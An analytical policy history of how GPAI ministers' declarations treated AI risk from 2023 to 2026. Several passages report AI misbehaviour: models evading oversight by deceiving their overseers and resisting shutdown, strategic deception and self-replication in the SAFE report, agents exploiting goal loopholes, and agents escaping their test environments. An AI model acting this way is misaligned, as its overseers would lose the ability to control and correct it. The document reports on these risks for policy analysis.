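GPAI's defenders can therefore reasonably argue that the July declaration covers disinformation from generative models, deliberate misuse and systems that behave in undesired ways, because the revised OECD principles do. In paragraph 4, ministers reaffirmed their commitment to the OECD Recommendation (and to UNESCO's on the ethics of AI, a reference that later became contentious), so on this view they did not need to repeat its contents.

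The argument is strong for disinformation and misuse, which ministers listed in paragraph 2 anyway, but weaker for loss of control. Paragraph 4 of the declaration only refers to the OECD's text, without mentioning that the OECD had just revised it or why. The relevant provision covers "undesired behaviour", which applies equally to a chatbot that insults users. The term "generative AI" appears in the Recommendation's background note but not in the principles. A reader would need to consult a report written for the OECD's Council to learn that the provision was related to humans losing control.

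The provision also depends on people being able to step in. The Seoul ministers were worried about a model that evades oversight by deceiving the people in charge of it, and a rule that there should be an off switch, "as appropriate", does not address a system that works to stop anyone using it. The principles also do not mention chemical or biological weapons. The OECD blog post *Evolving with innovation* describes it as a strength that the principles deal with "tangible AI risks" and leave "hypothetical scenarios" to other work. A disclaimer says the post does not necessarily reflect official views, but the post still weakens the case that the principles implicitly cover catastrophe.

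According to the concept note, every member had accepted either the Recommendation or the copy of its principles in GPAI's 2022 Terms of Reference, which has the 2019 wording. India, Senegal and Serbia were not among the Recommendation's 47 adherents in May 2024. Before July, India, which chaired GPAI, had therefore accepted the principles only in a version without the new provision. Paragraph 4 probably committed India to that provision, since the natural reading is that ministers meant the Recommendation as it then stood, but they did not say so.

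Treating a citation of the principles as coverage would also make even the Tokyo declaration a text on AI safety, because ministers cited them there too. The citation is good evidence of what members had accepted in principle, but paragraph 2 is better evidence of what they were prepared to say together about advanced AI in July 2024.

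## The Belgrade declaration of December 2024 and what followed to 2026

GPAI's ministers met in Belgrade on 3 and 4 December 2024, for the first time since the merger, and agreed on a declaration that, unlike July's, did not list AI's risks. They have not adopted another since.

### What ministers dropped

GPAI's *Belgrade Ministerial Declaration* (2024) keeps the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" but very little of the vocabulary that entered ministers' texts after ChatGPT's release.

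| Wording | New Delhi, December 2023 | New Delhi, July 2024 | Belgrade, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trustworthy" | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| "safe" | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| "risk" | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| "generative AI" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "advanced AI systems" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "frontier" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hiroshima process | yes | yes | no |
| AI safety summits | Bletchley | Bletchley, Seoul, Paris | Paris |

Ministers used the word "risk" three times, as often as in July, but no longer to introduce particular dangers. They wrote of mitigating "the risks across the AI system lifecycle", called on everyone to embrace AI as a catalyst for development while mitigating "its associated risks", and listed "risk identification and mitigation" among the topics for GPAI to study. The only problem they described in its own right was the AI divide between and within countries.

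That list of topics retains work, privacy, intellectual property and environmental impact from the July text, but as subjects for "evidence-based analysis" rather than as concerns. It omits disinformation, malicious use, harmful bias, lack of transparency and children's wellbeing. It adds biotechnology, which at Bletchley had been one of the fields where governments most feared frontier AI. The Belgrade text lists biotechnology straight after sustainable agriculture and doesn't suggest any danger, so ministers were more likely thinking of AI's uses in the field.

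In December 2023, they had recognised "the rapid pace of improvement in advanced AI systems". In Belgrade, they took note of international efforts to address "the rapid pace of AI development", without saying which efforts or which kind of AI.

They did recall the July declaration as the text that had announced the merger, but did not mention its paragraph on risks. Recalling the declaration could mean that its risk list still stood, though the omission makes that less certain.

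### How members agreed on the text

Forty-four countries and the EU now had to accept the wording. According to GPAI's *Council Record Summary* (2024), officials had settled the draft in earlier sessions, and the only recorded edit at the ministerial meeting removed the word "we" from the start of each sentence.

A delegation suggested adding a reference to UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which ministers had reaffirmed in July. The chair, Serbia's science minister Jelena Begović, replied that the membership "was not fully aligned" on it and proposed keeping the negotiated draft. The record does not show which members objected or why. Gender was also a sensitive subject, and one delegation put its own interpretation of the term in writing.

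The declaration is dated 4 December but was not adopted that day. Every delegation supported the text, but one needed more time for internal approval. That delegation may have been the EU. The Council of the European Union opened a written procedure on 18 December and completed it the next day, with all delegations in favour, and the EU had also approved the July text weeks after the meeting. However, a national government could also have needed more time. The Government of Serbia later announced that all 44 countries and the EU had consented to the declaration.

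### Why the wording became thinner

The record contains no argument about generative AI, advanced AI or the Hiroshima process, but it summarizes only the final session, and any such argument would probably have taken place during drafting.

The larger membership is the best-supported explanation. The UNESCO episode shows that a reference could be dropped within five months because some members no longer wanted it, or had never wanted it much. References to Hiroshima and Bletchley could have been dropped for the same reason. However, the 16 countries added by the merger were all OECD members, and there is no record of any of them objecting to language on advanced AI.

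Because of the merger, ministers also had other matters to cover. They confirmed that the partnership's name was GPAI "to remove any ongoing uncertainty", praised the outgoing chairs and looked forward to new members. But the July text focused even more on the merger and still included a paragraph on risk.

The division of labour with the safety summits has the same weakness. It helps explain why GPAI's ministers never mentioned biological weapons or loss of control, but the summits already existed in July, when ministers wrote their longest list of risks. It could explain the later change only if governments had since become more willing to leave the whole subject to the summits and the new AI safety institutes. Ministers welcomed the Paris summit, which is consistent with that, but they did not say so.

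### Bratislava without a declaration

Ministers had agreed to meet next in Bratislava, and Slovakia's plans were well advanced by May 2025. Slovakia announced a GPAI summit for 25 and 26 November, with a ministerial Council meeting, in a note to other EU governments (Council of the EU, *Global Partnership on AI Summit*, 2025). Ministers were to adopt a "Bratislava Declaration" welcoming GPAI's recent work and setting directions for 2026.

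Safety was a small part of the programme. The first day was about the future of AI, computing power, energy and data. The second included sessions on investment, agriculture and jobs, and one on safe and secure AI, with presentations on GPAI's generative AI safety project and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor.

Slovakia hosted a different AI event that week, the Bratislava AI Forum, from 24 to 26 November. According to Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, it consisted of a high-level summit on AI, a ministerial meeting on AI in education and an OECD forum on education and skills. Ethics, safety and responsible use came up as challenges for schools. Cedefop's account does not mention a GPAI Council meeting, and the OECD's list has no declaration from 2025.

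There seems to be no public explanation for the change. GPAI's next co-chairs did not mention the missing summit when they reported on the Council's meeting three months later. The gap does not show a disagreement over AI risk, because the planned declaration was mainly about the work programme and a scheduling or hosting problem would have had the same result.

### The co-chairs' statement of February 2026

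The Council finally met on 20 February 2026 in New Delhi, alongside India's AI Impact Summit, the successor to the Paris summit. The resulting *Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs* (2026), issued in the names of Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and South Korea's deputy prime minister Bae Kyunghoon, gives their account of what ministers discussed. Members did not adopt it as a declaration, so it is weaker evidence of what all of them would have signed.

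The terms "risk", "generative AI", "advanced AI systems" and "frontier" do not appear in the co-chairs' statement. The co-chairs described GPAI's mission as promoting AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", and welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia, which brought the membership to 46 countries and the EU. They referred to "shared values" but did not mention democracy or human rights, both of which ministers had affirmed in Belgrade.

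Two of the listed projects relate more closely to generative and advanced AI risks. The co-chairs reported that ministers wanted to improve the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code of conduct and get more organisations to take part. The Hiroshima process thus returned to a GPAI text after being absent from the Belgrade declaration. The co-chairs also listed "continuing analysis of emerging AI developments, including agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. None of the four declarations mentions agentic AI. The co-chairs presented it as a development to study and did not mention its risks.

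The Plenary met again in June 2026, but there is no sign of another Council meeting or ministerial text by early December.

### How the Hiroshima reporting framework works

In 2024, the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether companies were following the voluntary Hiroshima code. The OECD launched the resulting framework, a public questionnaire, at the Paris summit in February 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes 39 questions, most answered in free text, under seven themes: how an organisation identifies risks, manages them and secures its systems, informs users, governs itself and handles incidents, labels AI-generated content, invests in safety research, and serves wider human interests.

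Any organisation that develops or uses advanced AI can report if it is based in an OECD or GPAI country, or in one that has adhered to the OECD Recommendation. Bogen and colleagues define an advanced system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That describes almost any AI, so the word "advanced" adds little here.

An organisation attests that its answers are accurate, and the OECD publishes them in full. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not check whether the answers are true, and a listing does not certify compliance with the code. The OECD can remove an organisation that gave false information, acted against its own report or failed to update it within a year.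 Because it does not verify answers itself, it would usually depend on a journalist, researcher or whistleblower to find false ones.

Bogen and colleagues studied the 24 reports available by late November 2025. Japanese organisations submitted nine, American ones seven, and Canadian and German ones two each. South Korea, Israel, Denmark and Romania had one each. Eighteen reports came from organisations with at least 250 employees. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practice, while ten mixed this with details of specific models. Submitters valued the exercise internally, but the differences between reports make it hard to compare companies' precautions, and enabling that comparison was one of the framework's main purposes.

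Version 2.0, which the OECD launched in Paris on 28 May 2026, is meant to fix some of this. Several questions now combine tick boxes with free text, so a reader can count how many organisations report a given practice. The form distinguishes between organisations that build models, those that build applications and those that only use them, and it covers AI agents. It is also simpler, to attract small firms. More than 50 organisations had pledged to report by the launch, according to the OECD (2026), including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic, Google and Meta were not on the list, although organisations could report without pledging.

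The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* records that the OECD received 31 reports between June and September 2026, up from 25 in the whole of 2025. This increase does not necessarily mean that more is known about the most dangerous systems, because version 2.0 was designed to bring in organisations that do not build them.

The framework partly overlaps with EU law that already binds companies. Ségerie and Salter, in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, report a comparison by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, which found that 80% of the new questions touch on requirements in the EU's rules and that 58% of those align strongly or partly. So a little under half of all the new questions align with EU requirements. A company that complies with EU law can therefore reuse much of its evidence, and the framework makes that information public.

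The framework is the nearest thing GPAI's ministers have to a practical link with the severe risks their declarations omit. Under the code on which it is based, developers should consider weapons, cyberattacks and self-replicating models. But it is voluntary, and what the public learns depends on what each company chooses to write.

### The Safety and Assurance of Generative AI project

GPAI's experts had meanwhile written directly about those severe risks in the SAFE project. The project became the core mission of the new Tokyo centre, which belongs to Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT). NICT's *SAFE Project* sets out three steps: identify existing work on AI safety, assess how effective it is, and present solutions to GPAI's members.

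The centre invited about 400 OECD and GPAI experts to apply and chose 18. They had little time, because they first met in October 2024 and the project concluded at the end of that year. They held seven working group meetings, and their two reports came out in 2025.

Hodes and Corruble (2025), in *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape*, open with the risk of human extinction, citing a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave outcomes that bad at least a 10% chance. They divide the dangers into malicious use, such as bioterrorism and automated hacking; side effects on society, such as bias and job losses; and misalignment, where a system does not act as people intend. Under misalignment they list strategic deception, self-replication and loss of control, none of which GPAI's ministers have ever named.

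The main product is a searchable database of about 80 articles that links each risk to possible solutions, so users can see which risks have none. This completes the first of the project's three steps. The second is mostly missing. Hodes and Corruble say the database primarily catalogues solutions and does not comprehensively evaluate how effective they are. The published report still has a placeholder where the database's web address should be.

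The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, provided part of the funding, which may have influenced the emphasis. The research partners included a Beijing institute for AI safety, although China is not a member of GPAI.

The companion report, *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025), covers testing, data and the work of national AI safety institutes. Its eight recommendations include stronger cooperation between those institutes and incident reports detailed enough to show which part of a system failed. The boldest is that governments should recognise how unstable agentic AI systems are and "challenge companies to stop their developments". The recommendation gives little evidence for so drastic a step, citing mainly companies' fundraising and their race to build more general AI. An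 addendum from September 2025 makes a better case by explaining that agents can exploit loopholes in badly specified goals, that errors can spread between connected agents, and that it is often unclear who is responsible for the damage.

Both reports carry a notice that GPAI and OECD members did not approve them, because the experts had planned the work before the merger. The experts could therefore write freely about extinction and a halt to agents, but no government had to respond. Five months after the addendum, the co-chairs mentioned agentic AI only as a subject for further analysis.

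The Tokyo centre also turned to other topics. The four themes of its May 2025 workshop were AI in poorer countries, compatibility between governance frameworks, multilingual AI and open-source AI, according to the ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025*. Safety came up in the discussions but was not a theme.

### After agents escaped their test environments

*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, an OECD article dated 4 December 2026, begins with recent incidents in which agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing environments. Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé wrote it as individual experts, with a disclaimer that their views are not necessarily those of the OECD, GPAI or its members.

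They argue that governments normally choose a response in proportion to how likely a harmful event is and how bad it would be, but cannot estimate either with any confidence for many AI risks. There is little history to go on, the systems change quickly, and behaviour in a test does not always predict behaviour in use. Officials may know that AI can help with certain cyberattacks, for example, without knowing how many more attacks to expect. If they wait for conclusive data, it may arrive too late.

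The three authors draw on a guide developed with the support of the Montreal institute Mila. The guide proposes that governments put more effort into resilience by reducing weak points, limiting how far damage can spread, and keeping the ability to change course. Governments can do this without forecasting which accident will happen. The proposal does not answer the hardest question for a government: how much to spend on protection, or how far to restrict a technology, when nobody can say how likely the harm is.

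In Belgrade, ministers promised "evidence-based analysis" of "risk identification and mitigation". That remains useful for risks that people can identify and measure, but it gives no guidance to a government that has to act before it has the evidence, which is the situation the experts describe. The comparison is a little unfair to the ministers, who wrote two years earlier and have apparently not met as a Council since February 2026, so they have had no occasion to respond together to the escapes.

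Some leaders have addressed the safety of powerful AI outside GPAI. On 9 November 2026, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) affirmed a common responsibility to build "advanced artificial intelligence" that is safe and secure. Its first sentence includes the word "advanced", which GPAI's ministers dropped in Belgrade.
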